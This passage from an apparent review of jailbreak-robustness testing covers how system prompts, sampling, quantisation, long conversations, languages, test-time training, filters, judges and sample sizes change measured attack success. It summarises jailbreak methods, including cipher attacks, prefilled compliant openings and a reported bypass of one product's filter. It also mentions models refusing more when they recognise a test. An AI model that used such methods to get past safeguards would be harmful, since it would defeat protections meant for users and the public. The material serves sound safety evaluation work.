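| Llama-2-13B | 0% (0–14%) | 14% (6–38%) | 0% (0–10%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% (4–6%) | 88% (72–84%) | 0% (0–0%) |
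| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% (2–12%) | 90% (38–86%) | 54% (2–58%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% (12–18%) | 92% (90–96%) | 86% (76–90%) |
| Mistral-7B | 16% (12–26%) | 98% (92–100%) | 8% (8–20%) |
| Vicuna-7B | 36% (26–40%) | 96% (94–98%) | 82% (82–86%) |

The largest rise in attack success was from 2% to 58%, when LAA attacked Llama-2-7B under the conscientious prompt. But a new system prompt can also make an attack less successful. AutoDAN's success rate against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2% under the agreeable prompt.

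In 18 of the 21 pairs of model and attack, the attack succeeded more often under at least one personality prompt than under the default, but chance alone could produce a similar count. If the six conditions differed only by chance, the default would have the highest rate in about one pair in six, so another condition would beat it in 17 or 18 pairs (fewer if there were many ties). Half of the 18 rises were also 4 percentage points or less, which is one or two requests out of 50. The largest shifts are better evidence, because chance is very unlikely to turn one success in 50 into 29.

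A developer can't solve the problem by choosing a safe personality, because a personality's effect depends on the attack and on the prompt's wording. The conscientious prompt that raised LAA's success against Llama-2-7B by 56 points left AutoDAN's success against the same model at 16%. On Llama-2-13B, LAA's default success rate was 14%. It was 6% under the original agreeable prompt but averaged 18.4% over ten rewordings of that prompt, so the same personality looked protective in the original wording and slightly harmful on average across the rewordings. Park and colleagues instead emphasise that the five personalities kept the same order after rewording.

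Few companies would give their assistant a neurotic personality, so Park and colleagues also tried LAA with 15 prompts that people had shared online for practical roles, such as English tutor or data analyst. They chose these at random from 51 that met their length and content criteria. On Llama-2-13B, the attack's success rate ranged from 4% for a performance engineer to 64% for a philosophy tutor. On Llama-2-7B, all 15 prompts raised the rate above the default 2%, to between 10% and 86%. The philosophy tutor was the least safe role on the larger model but the fourth safest on the smaller one, so a company can't rely on a role prompt just because it was safer on a different model.

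The biggest shift depends on which requests the testers use. For Llama-2-7B, it also appeared on the full set of 520 requests from which the 50 came, where the conscientious prompt raised LAA's success rate from 1.5% to 54%. But on two other collections of requests, LAA never succeeded against this model in any condition. Those two tests used a cruder judge that looks for stock refusal phrases. When this judge errs, it usually counts a harmless reply as a success, so it is unlikely to have hidden a large rise.

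All seven models are small by current standards, and most are several years old. The main results also come from one judge, GPT-4, which agreed with human experts on 92 of 100 sampled replies. The figures are therefore not estimates for current commercial systems, but they do show how little a default test can reveal about other configurations. LAA succeeded against Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B at almost the same rate by default, but under the personality prompts its lowest success rate was 72% against Llama-3-8B and 38% against Llama-3.1-8B.

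An attacker who knew the system prompt could repeat the search with it in place. When Park and colleagues tried this with LAA, the attack's success rate changed by at most 12 points and seldom rose. But in a check on one model, about 80% of the searches produced attack text identical to the original, so the attack had barely adapted. A search that made better use of the system prompt might succeed more often.

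### Randomness in the replies

The 2% figure for Llama-2-7B also depends on a sampling setting. Park and colleagues ran their main tests at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, but the original LAA results used temperature 1. At temperature 1, LAA succeeded against Llama-2-7B 20% of the time in the default condition, and results varied less across the six conditions. Part of the 56-point rise is therefore due to a baseline setting where the attack worked unusually badly.

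Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, studied how sampling randomness changes models' replies to harmful requests when no jailbreak is used. He sent 876 plainly worded harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. A judge classed every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the class changed at least once across the 20 settings for 18% to 28% of the requests. Requests for copyrighted text, where it is often unclear what the model should do, were by far the least stable.

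Higher temperature did not make these models comply more on average. Compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, though Larsen suspects that some replies had become less coherent. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. Within a family, jailbreaks generally did succeed more often at higher temperatures, although for DeepSeek the rate only moved between 2.9% and 3.0%. Because these results conflict, a tester cannot reliably correct for temperature afterwards and needs to test at the setting that users will get.

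### Compressed copies

Models on phones and laptops are usually quantised, meaning their weights are rounded to take up less memory. A 4-bit copy allows each weight only 16 possible values. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their quantised copies and registered the main tests in advance.

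The copies changed in different ways. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear change on these prompts, but when Kaya supplied the first words of a compliant reply, its share of harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Measured by human labels, the rise was 19 points instead of 6, with a wide margin of error. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

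An 8-bit copy served as a control for ordinary instability. When the replies began with supplied words, 8-bit rounding changed the judge's verdict on 3% to 10% of requests, but the changes went both ways and the overall rate hardly changed. So if a compressed model answers a few requests that the original did not, that isn't evidence that compression weakened it.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding would have the same effect. Randomly shuffling the rounding errors among the weights, which keeps their size but destroys their pattern, had an average effect close to zero. Reversing the sign of every error reversed the shift. So the effect comes from the particular errors that a compression program makes. Another common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed neither of the two affected models, so a safety claim that describes a configuration only as "4-bit" is not precise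 enough.

People who compress models often check that the copy still writes well and assume it is still safe, which makes text quality a proxy for safety. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this assumption on 45 compressed copies of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten of the copies, refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while quality stayed about the same or improved. The largest fall was in a copy of Llama-3.2-1B whose score for similarity to reference texts rose by 8 points. The six Q4_K_M copies changed by less than 3 points on the judge's measure of refusal, which fits Kaya's result for that format.

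The two studies got different results for Llama-3.2-3B. Kaya's standard 4-bit copy complied less often than the original, but two of Kadadekar's 4-bit copies refused 21 to 23 points less often. The studies used different prompts and different compression methods, and either could explain the difference. In either case, anyone releasing a compressed copy should test that copy directly.

Inspecting the model's internal activations would take less work, since earlier research linked refusal to a single direction in them. Park and colleagues found that LAA succeeded most under the system prompts that moved Llama-2-13B furthest along a similar direction. But Kadadekar found the refusal direction almost unchanged in compressed copies that refused far less, and Kaya found movement along it in copies that behaved as before. This measurement would be another proxy, and so far it has been unreliable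 for compressed models.

### Longer conversations

Many safety tests send one request and score one reply. Salmani and Lewis (2026) continued the conversation past the first reply in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the original goal.

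The judge rated 85% to 100% of first replies as safe, depending on the model and request. By the sixth reply the range was 38% to 61%, and by the fifty-first it was 15% to 44%. Salmani and Lewis ran 2,500 conversations at the longest length for each combination of model and request. They kept scoring after the first unsafe reply, so the later figures include replies that continue an earlier failure.

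The attack was not strictly fixed in this experiment because the simulated user responded to what the model wrote, so some of the decline may be an attacker gap. Salmani and Lewis argue against this explanation because the judge rated more of the user's messages as safe later on, while the model's replies kept getting worse. They acknowledge, however, that a harmless-looking follow-up question can still pursue a harmful goal. Two requests and one judge are too few to establish a general rate of decline, but a model that clearly refuses a request at first may not refuse the tenth version of it.

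Safety can decline as early as the second turn of a conversation. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical conversations in Japanese, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third.

### Other languages

Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that the language in which safeguards fail most often varies between models. They used 315 harmful prompts, each in ten languages, and had a judge score 1.9 million replies. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as researchers have long expected for languages with little training data. But 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 Grok configurations, failed most often in English. The Grok configurations had an average failure rate of 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

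A model might seem safer in Bengali only because it didn't understand the request. Zhang, Patel and colleagues checked this for Grok and found signs of incomprehension in 2.2% of replies, so incomprehension explains little of the difference.

For some newer models, the gap has nearly disappeared on the same prompts. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated the test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026, and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had unsafe rates in low-resource and high-resource languages within 1% of each other. That result covers one fixed set of translated prompts, and other attacks may produce a different pattern. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) compared six models in ten languages and found that widely used languages tended to be safer for plain requests but more vulnerable to jailbreaks. An English-only test can therefore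 be too optimistic or too pessimistic about other languages, depending on the model and the prompt.

### Models that train on the request

Some newer systems change their weights while answering. In test-time training, the model takes a few training steps on the user's request or on related examples, writes its answer with the adjusted weights and then discards the adjustment. This can improve its performance on difficult tasks, but the weights that produce the answer differ from the ones the developer tested.

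In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) first let models train on only the harmful request itself. They drew ten replies to each of 50 requests and counted a request as a success if at least one reply was harmful. The average success rate across models rose from 4% to 17% when they trained with LoRA. The two largest models hardly changed. Llama-3-70B went from 4% to at most 8%, and Qwen3-32B never exceeded 2%.

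More training did not always do more damage. Qwen3-8B went from 0% to 16% after one training step, but was at 2% after five. A provider that tested the feature with five steps but released it with one would have missed most of the effect.

Attacks succeeded much more often when the attacker could also supply training data. The success rate averaged 95% with five examples that paired a harmful request with the opening words of a compliant answer, and 93% with only the opening of the desired answer to the request itself. The provider makes this possible by offering the feature, but the attacker also has to do something new, so these results combine a configuration gap with an attacker gap. Antonelli and colleagues propose a detector that checks whether the training steps have made the model more likely to produce harmful text. It caught their basic attacks, but they don't expect it to withstand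 attackers who adapt to it.

### A filter alone and a filter in a product

Developers can test a filter by itself by counting how many harmful prompts it misses. In a product, the filter works alongside a model that refuses some requests anyway. Suppose a filter misses 10 of 100 attack prompts, and the model without the filter gives harmful answers to 30 of the same 100. The product could fail on none of them, if the model refuses all 10 prompts that the filter misses, or on as many as 10, if the model answers them all. The counts from the two separate tests aren't enough to work out the product's actual failure rate.

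The 30% in this example was measured with filters off. It describes the model alone, so it matters for anyone who gets past the filter or never faces it, such as a person who has downloaded the weights. It doesn't show that the product's safeguards failed, because the testers had removed one of them. A result with filters on describes the product as ordinary users encounter it, but doesn't show how much of the protection comes from the filter. Two products could both fail on 2% of attacks with filters on, but if someone got past the filters, one might still refuse most requests while the other answered nearly all of them.

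Anthropic's Mythos 5 has the same base model as Fable 5 but fewer restrictions, and only approved organisations can use it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. A robustness result for Fable 5 therefore can't be carried over to Mythos 5.

An update can also make test results out of date, as happened with Fable 5. After Amazon researchers found a way round its safeguards, Anthropic trained a new filter, so tests of the old one no longer describe the protection users have. The Decoder reports that the new filter blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but this is a static result for a technique Anthropic already knew about. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during everyday programming.

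When the filter blocks a request, the product passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. This model could find the same software flaws that the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify, so a user whose request is blocked may still get the answer. A test of the filter alone would count every such request as stopped. To measure the product's protection, testers would also have to score the older model's reply.

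Even an exact copy of the deployed product, with the same system prompt, sampling settings and filters, can behave differently in a test if the model recognises the test. Benchmark requests are often short, blunt and public, and may have appeared in the model's training data. If the model refuses more often when a request looks like one of these, the test will overstate how often it refuses similar requests from users. Test requests that closely resemble real use should reduce this error.

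## How far can scoring and sample size mislead?

Even testers who copy the deployed system exactly must decide which replies count as harmful and how many replies to collect. Either choice can change the reported success rate severalfold.

A judge usually gives each reply a score, and the testers count the attack as successful if the score passes a threshold. Let p be the true share of harmful replies, d the share of these that the judge detects, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Then

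measured success rate = dp + f(1 − p)

Suppose a judge detects 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. If 1% of replies are harmful, the measured rate is 3.9%, and about three quarters of the flagged replies are harmless. A defence that halved the true rate would lower the measured rate only to 3.4%, so it would look almost useless. When most attacks succeed, missed detections matter more. If 80% of replies are harmful, the measured rate is about 73%.

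### The same replies under two judges

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, measured the effect of the judge by scoring the same 12 million replies with two judges. The replies came from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which answered 100 randomly perturbed versions of each of 400 harmful requests, 300 times per version. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of the replies. The classifier from HarmBench, a standard jailbreak benchmark, flagged 0.3%, about a fifteenth as many. Only 0.12% of the replies were flagged by both judges.

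To find out which judge was right, Biroli read 500 replies from a separate run of 4 million on the same model, without seeing the judges' verdicts. A reply counted as harmful if it gave even part of what was requested. The table leaves out 37 unclear cases.

| Verdict | Replies in the run | Harmful on reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges flagged it | 5,092 | 84 of 96 |
| Only Granite, on the 20 hardest requests | 2,893 | 2 of 97 |
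| Only Granite, on other requests | 166,159 | 11 of 90 |
| Only HarmBench | 6,118 | 61 of 84 |
| Neither | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 |

After weighting for the size of each group, Biroli estimates that 14% of Granite's flags were correct, compared with 79% of HarmBench's. HarmBench was more accurate when it flagged a reply, but both judges may have missed most of the harmful replies (last row). If 3 in 96 of the unflagged replies were harmful, that group contains about 119,000 harmful replies, roughly four times as many as all the flagged groups together. The true rate of harmful replies would then be about 3.7%. HarmBench's 0.3% would be far too low, and Granite's 4.4% would be close only by accident, since most of its flags were wrong.

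Three replies are weak evidence, and from the uncertainty in that row alone, the true rate could be about 2% to 9%. But even if it is only about 2%, HarmBench's figure is too low. Testers who check only the replies that a judge flags can find its false positives but not the harmful replies it missed. When attacks rarely succeed, the missed replies can outnumber the detected ones.

### Compliance and useful harm

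A model can comply with a harmful request and still give the attacker nothing useful, because the answer is wrong, vague or garbled. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that weaker judges often count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, which makes attacks look more effective than they are.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured how much accuracy Anthropic's Claude models lose when a question is placed inside a jailbreak. They used five sets of harmless multiple-choice biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. They tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which hide the text in a cipher. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of prompting and kept the best score.

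Haiku 4.5, the least capable model tested, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% at its maximum thinking effort, partly because stronger models can decode ciphers that weaker ones can't. A developer who measured the loss on a small model and assumed a larger one would lose as much would therefore overestimate the protection.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the attack. On the three models that Anthropic protects with its constitutional classifiers, one complex cipher got between 52% and 92% of 25 harmful requests past the filter, but it reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which searches automatically for text that gets a request past the filter, succeeded on 92% to 100% and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. A test that counted only whether requests got through, without a limit on lost accuracy like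 TamperBench's, would make the two attacks look about equally dangerous on the model where the cipher did best. Leaving out capability can also make a defence look too good, because damaging the whole model lowers its harmfulness score.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers of frontier models should not count on jailbreaks to make answers less useful. They tested only one family of models, and they assume that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against Anthropic's current filters. In a preliminary test on a longer, multi-step task, some of the jailbreaks still reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals by an average of 40%.

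### One reply per prompt

Even a perfect judge can give a misleading result if it scores only one reply to each prompt. Angell, Brinkmann and He collected ten replies from each of 20 open-weight models to 10,329 jailbreak prompts and scored every reply from 0 to 1. For most prompts, all ten replies got the same score. But for nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from 0 to 1, and for about a quarter the range was at least 0.75.

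Some of this variation may come from the judge, a language model that could score similar replies differently. Whatever the cause, the rate per attempt and the rate per target can differ widely on such prompts. For example, if nine replies score 0 and one scores 1, the average is 0.1 and the maximum is 1.

Published results do not always contain enough information to work out the rate of harm per response. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The card reports harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, but the testers drew five responses to each prompt. If each of the four prompts had at least one harmful response, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% (4 of 1,640) to 1.2% (20 of 1,640).

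### Repeated attempts

The calculation that turned a 1% success rate into 98% over 392 independent tries gives 63% over 100 tries. It assumes that every prompt has the same chance of success on each try. If half the prompts never work and the other half work 2% of the time, the average is still 1% per try, but only 43% of prompts are expected to succeed at least once in 100 tries (½ × (1 − 0.98^100)).

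| Attempts per prompt | Every prompt at 1% | Half at 0%, half at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 50% |

Two systems can look the same when a tester tries each prompt once, even if 1,000 attempts per prompt would show one failing on almost every prompt and the other on only half.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took a single reply to each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests at temperature 0, then drew 10,000 replies to each request at temperature 1.

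| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Large samples also multiply the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would find at least one "harmful" reply to 63% of requests even if the model never wrote one. The judge can't have been wrong that often on every model, because Olmo-3-7B's figure would then be much higher than 17.9%. If the judge's error rate were the same for every model, it would have to be below about 2 in 100,000 harmless replies.

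But judges don't necessarily make errors evenly. On the 20 hardest requests in Biroli's audit, Granite flagged about 1.4% of replies, and almost all of these flags were false. At that rate, a request the model always handled safely would have a 76% chance of counting as broken after 100 attempts. Under Granite's verdicts, all 400 requests eventually counted as broken, but 39 survived 10,000 attempts when a success required both judges to agree. Anyone who counts a target as broken after one success in many attempts should therefore have a person read the replies that decided the result.

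These calculations also assume that the chance of success stays the same from one attempt to the next, but an attacker who learns from failures can raise it. If the chance starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points after each failure, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is more than 99%, instead of 63%. The targets are not independent either, because an attacker can reuse whatever worked on one request. Attackers can also give up on hopeless requests. In the example where half the prompts never work, an attacker who concentrated on the vulnerable half would succeed on 87% of those prompts within 100 attempts. The true figure can also be lower than the calculated one if the defender closes accounts that send suspicious requests.

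### What a clean run can show

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^300. Setting that equal to 5% and solving gives an upper bound on p of about 1%, with 95% confidence. For small rates, the bound after n attempts is close to 3/n.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If none of them succeeds against a system, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/520) = 0.57%, or about one in 174. The system may be much safer than that, but this result isn't enough to show it. The bound also applies to single attempts. A system with an attack success rate of 0.57% could pass this test and still have a 44% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts.

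Kaur extends this reasoning into a guide to how large a test has to be. The model compares two hypotheses about a system. Under the first, its harm rate is elevated, at p. Under the second, the rate is acceptable, at r times p. The ratio r is therefore the size of the improvement that the tester wants to establish, and r = 0.5 means that the acceptable system fails half as often. A clean run of n independent trials multiplies the odds of elevated risk by

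Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

A clean run is weaker evidence against elevated risk when the harm is rarer. With p = 1%, r = 0.5 and 520 prompts, Λ is about 0.07, so someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely would give elevated risk a probability of 7% after a clean run. With p = 0.1%, Λ is 0.77 and the probability falls only from 50% to 43%.

The next table gives Kaur's sample sizes for r = 0.5. False certification means that a system with the harm rate in the column heading produces no failures in the test.

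| Claim after a clean run | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate has some 95% upper bound | Any size | Any size | Any size | Any size |
| Odds of elevated risk fall 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Chance of false certification is below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds of elevated risk fall 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
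| Odds of elevated risk fall 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public benchmarks that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions, which is enough for every claim in the first column but only the first two in the second. Kaur concludes that benchmarks work well for common harms, but that no benchmark of practical size could provide the evidence needed for sufficiently rare ones, so developers need a different kind of evidence for those.

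The required sample size depends heavily on r. At a harm rate of 1%, reducing the odds tenfold takes 458 prompts if the acceptable system fails half as often, 255 if it fails a tenth as often, and about 2,280 if it fails nine tenths as often. A sample size from the table therefore means little unless the tester also says how large a difference matters.

The model also considers only two possible failure rates. In the 520-prompt example, even the "acceptable" system fails 0.5% of the time and would produce a clean run in only 7% of tests. A clean run on AdvBench therefore suggests that the true rate is lower than both.

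At a harm rate of 1%, a run of 520 prompts with one harmful reply is still evidence of safety, as Kaur acknowledges, because the elevated-risk hypothesis predicts about five harmful replies and the acceptable-risk hypothesis predicts between two and three. A clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence of safety, a comparison that is easy to misread as showing that one harmful reply counts against the system. One harmful reply does count against the system at a harm rate of 0.1%, where it is stronger evidence of elevated risk than a clean run is of safety.

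Real tests also break the assumption that trials are independent. Benchmarks often include many prompts based on the same template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the sample size n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%.

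Scoring errors also affect the upper bound on the harm rate, because the calculation covers only harm that the judge detects. If the judge detects 40% of harmful replies, finding none in a test of 520 prompts is still consistent with a true rate of up to 1.4%.

The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two benchmarks with about 9,000 real user messages and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the user messages. Nearly all of those users were presumably not attacking anything, so this doesn't show that the benchmarks misrepresent attackers. Kaur couldn't find a large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with.

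In Kaur's framework, an expert who sends 100 prompts and adapts each to the previous reply has run only one trial. That trial can still be strong evidence. If the expert's campaign would break 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign reduces the odds of elevated risk by a factor of 9. If it would break 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign reduces those odds only by a factor of 1.5. To use this reasoning, testers have to know how often the campaign breaks a system known to be unsafe, and Kaur writes that developers almost never report this.

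### Forecasting failures that are too rare to observe

Testers can't send as many prompts as millions of users will, so some researchers try to predict rare failures from smaller samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test prompt produces a harmful reply. This estimate is useful even for prompts that never produce one in the test, because a chance of one in a thousand is more worrying than one in a billion. The researchers then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases.

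For a prompt with probability p, they define a score ψ = −log(−log p). The theory of extreme values suggests that, near the top of the range, the score exceeded by one prompt in n follows a straight line:

−log n = aψ + b

The forecasting method fits the line's parameters, a and b, to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line to larger numbers of prompts, n. In an invented example, the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a success probability of 10^−4, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 10^−3. Because the line is straight, every tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here three quarters. The forecast probability is therefore 10^−2.25 (0.6%) for the most dangerous prompt in 10,000 and 10^−1.69 (2%) for the most dangerous in 100,000.

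Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten.

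These tests also gave the method favourable conditions. The small and large samples came from the same language model following one instruction, and the simulated attackers did not adapt. The method can therefore forecast the effect of more people sending similar prompts, but not the effect of a new kind of attack. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues also used a quicker proxy, such as the probability of one particular harmful sentence, instead of judging whether a reply was harmful.

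Angell, Singhal and colleagues try to remove that last limitation by estimating the probability of any reply that a judge would call harmful. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe copy, sample replies from the copy, and correct for the alteration. Each harmful reply x counts not as 1 but as

weight(x) = probability of x under the original model / probability of x under the unsafe copy

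If one in ten replies from the unsafe copy is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 from the original, the copy's harmful replies have an average weight of 0.001. In 500 samples from the copy, the weights of about 50 harmful replies would add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct estimate of one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would probably find no harmful replies in 500 attempts. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, but it needs access to the model's internals. It can also underestimate the rate if the unsafe copy rarely produces the kinds of harmful reply that the original does.

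In the same experiments, rewording a request, with no attempt to attack the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor predictor of the risk when another user words the same request differently.

Biroli tested a different kind of forecast, the share of requests for which no attempt will have succeeded after many more tries. Earlier researchers often assumed that this share falls as a fixed power of the number of attempts. Biroli fitted several formulas to results from up to 100 altered versions of each request and compared their predictions with results from up to 10,000. The fixed-power formula's predictions were off by a factor of up to 20 on average, depending on the model and judge. Those from a formula by Feng and colleagues were off by a factor of up to about 2, and those from Biroli's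 own by at most 1.2.

An earlier version of Biroli's fit left out requests with fewer than three successes, and under the strictest scoring it did worse than the formula by Feng and colleagues. Requests that almost never succeed in testing provide much of the information about what will happen later, so dropping them biases the sample used for the forecast. Biroli's formula also applies only to attacks whose attempts are independent of each other, not to adaptive methods such as PAIR.

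## How should a defence be tested against different kinds of attackers?

No tester can try every attacker, and researchers disagree about which ones to test a defence against. Some would use the strongest attacker anyone can build, with no artificial limit on computing power. Others would use attackers with realistic access and budgets, because a defence that makes attacks slow or expensive prevents some attacks even if it eventually fails.

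### The strongest attacker or a realistic one

Nasr and colleagues argue for testing defences against the strongest attacker, because when computing power is limited, an attack may fail for lack of resources rather than because the defence is strong. They accept that a defence may rely on attacks requiring a lot of computation, as encryption does, but only if breaking it would take more than current technology can provide. A defence that fails after a cluster of graphics processors has run for 24 hours doesn't meet this standard. Their argument also makes practical sense, because a well-funded team that finds a working attack can publish it for everyone else to use.

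One reason to test against realistic attackers is that an attack can cost more than they would gain from it. In an invented example, each attempt has a 0.4% chance of success, and the provider closes the attacker's account after every failure. An attacker needs about 250 attempts on average, so if a new account costs $10, one success costs about $2,500. Someone who stands to gain $500 won't try. A test that gives the attacker unlimited resources would class this defence as broken, the same as one that anybody could beat for $1.

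Requiring defences to withstand the strongest attacker can also push developers towards ones whose drawbacks for users outweigh their benefits. Carlini and colleagues accept that if attacks are very unlikely and mistakes do little harm, any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs may be too much.

The unlimited test shows whether anyone can break the defence, which matters most when a single success would be disastrous or when attackers can share what they find. The realistic test measures how often particular people will break the defence and with what resources. It is more useful when harm grows with the number of successes and the provider can respond to them, as with spam. But limiting attackers to realistic access doesn't justify a weak search for attacks. Carlini and colleagues point out that almost any plausible attacker who can run 100 steps of a search can also run 1,000.

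Language models make both kinds of test harder to design. Research on image classifiers often limited the attacker to changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, so "the strongest attacker" had an exact meaning. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that attacks on language models have no such limit, because any text might bring out a harmful reply. It is also unclear which successes should count, since a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful text gets a harmful reply but learns nothing new.

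Scoring is harder too. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a defence uses the testers' judge as its own filter and blocks everything the judge labels unsafe. The defence would get a perfect score, even if it let through every harmful reply the judge misses.

Rando and colleagues agree that complex systems that make failures unlikely have clearly protected users, but they object to treating such systems as good enough, because complexity and secrecy prevent rigorous testing. They think developers may have made progress against average attacks but have barely improved protection in the worst case. They ask researchers to state whether a paper studies a real vulnerability or tries to advance scientific understanding, since a vaguely defined attack can be valuable for the first purpose but not the second. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote this paper, the one by Nasr and colleagues,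 and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, so the three are not independent endorsements of testing against strong attackers.

If testers include several attackers and record the resources each one used, the same test can show both whether the defence breaks and how many resources it takes to break it.

### Writing down the claim and the attackers

Testing a defence starts with a written claim about what a given attacker can achieve. For example, developers might claim that someone with an ordinary account, who knows how the defence works and can send 10,000 queries, will get harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 200 listed requests. Without a claim like this, developers can redefine the attacker after seeing which attacks succeed.

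The next step is to list the attackers by access, skill, budget, the model they can practise on, and goal. For a chatbot whose weights might leak, an invented list could look like this:

| Attacker | Access | Skill | Budget | Practice model | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Finished replies | Copies published prompts | 20 queries | None | Any forbidden answer |
| Persistent amateur | Finished replies | Runs public attack software | 10,000 queries | A small public model | A usable answer to one request |
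| Professional team | Finished replies and the defence's design | Invents new attacks | Six months | A close copy of the system | A method that works on most requests |
| Person with the weights | Everything | Retrains models | 5,000 training steps | The model itself | A model that never refuses |

Testers who skip the list can end up with many nearly identical attackers, as in the original test of TAR. The list should include the attacker's goal because it determines what counts as a successful attack. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, the owner of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, not about harmless ones that raise an alarm.

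Testing a defence against an attacker who doesn't know it exists adds little to an evaluation. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their 2017 study of detectors only to show that some defences failed even against it. By 2019 they regretted not having made this purpose clear, and Carlini and colleagues asked researchers to stop citing the study as a reason to test against such attackers.

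### Checking that each attack works

Before attacking the defended system, testers should run every attack on the same system without its defence. If an attack fails there, as the static attack on GPT-5 Mini did, testers can't learn anything about the defence from it.

Removing everything the developers added may hide a subtler problem. Developers often make further changes to a model to offset side effects of the defence, and these changes can disrupt an attack by accident. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend removing only the protective parts and leaving the rest. If the attack still fails, the remaining changes have probably broken the attack. They suggest similar checks for other cases:

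- If a defence relies on randomness, testers can fix the random choice to one value. The attack should then succeed, and its success should fall as they gradually restore the randomness.
- If a defence has an adjustable strength, the attack should succeed when the strength is low.
- If testers have invented a new attack, they should try it on a defence that others have already broken or on a model that they have weakened on purpose.

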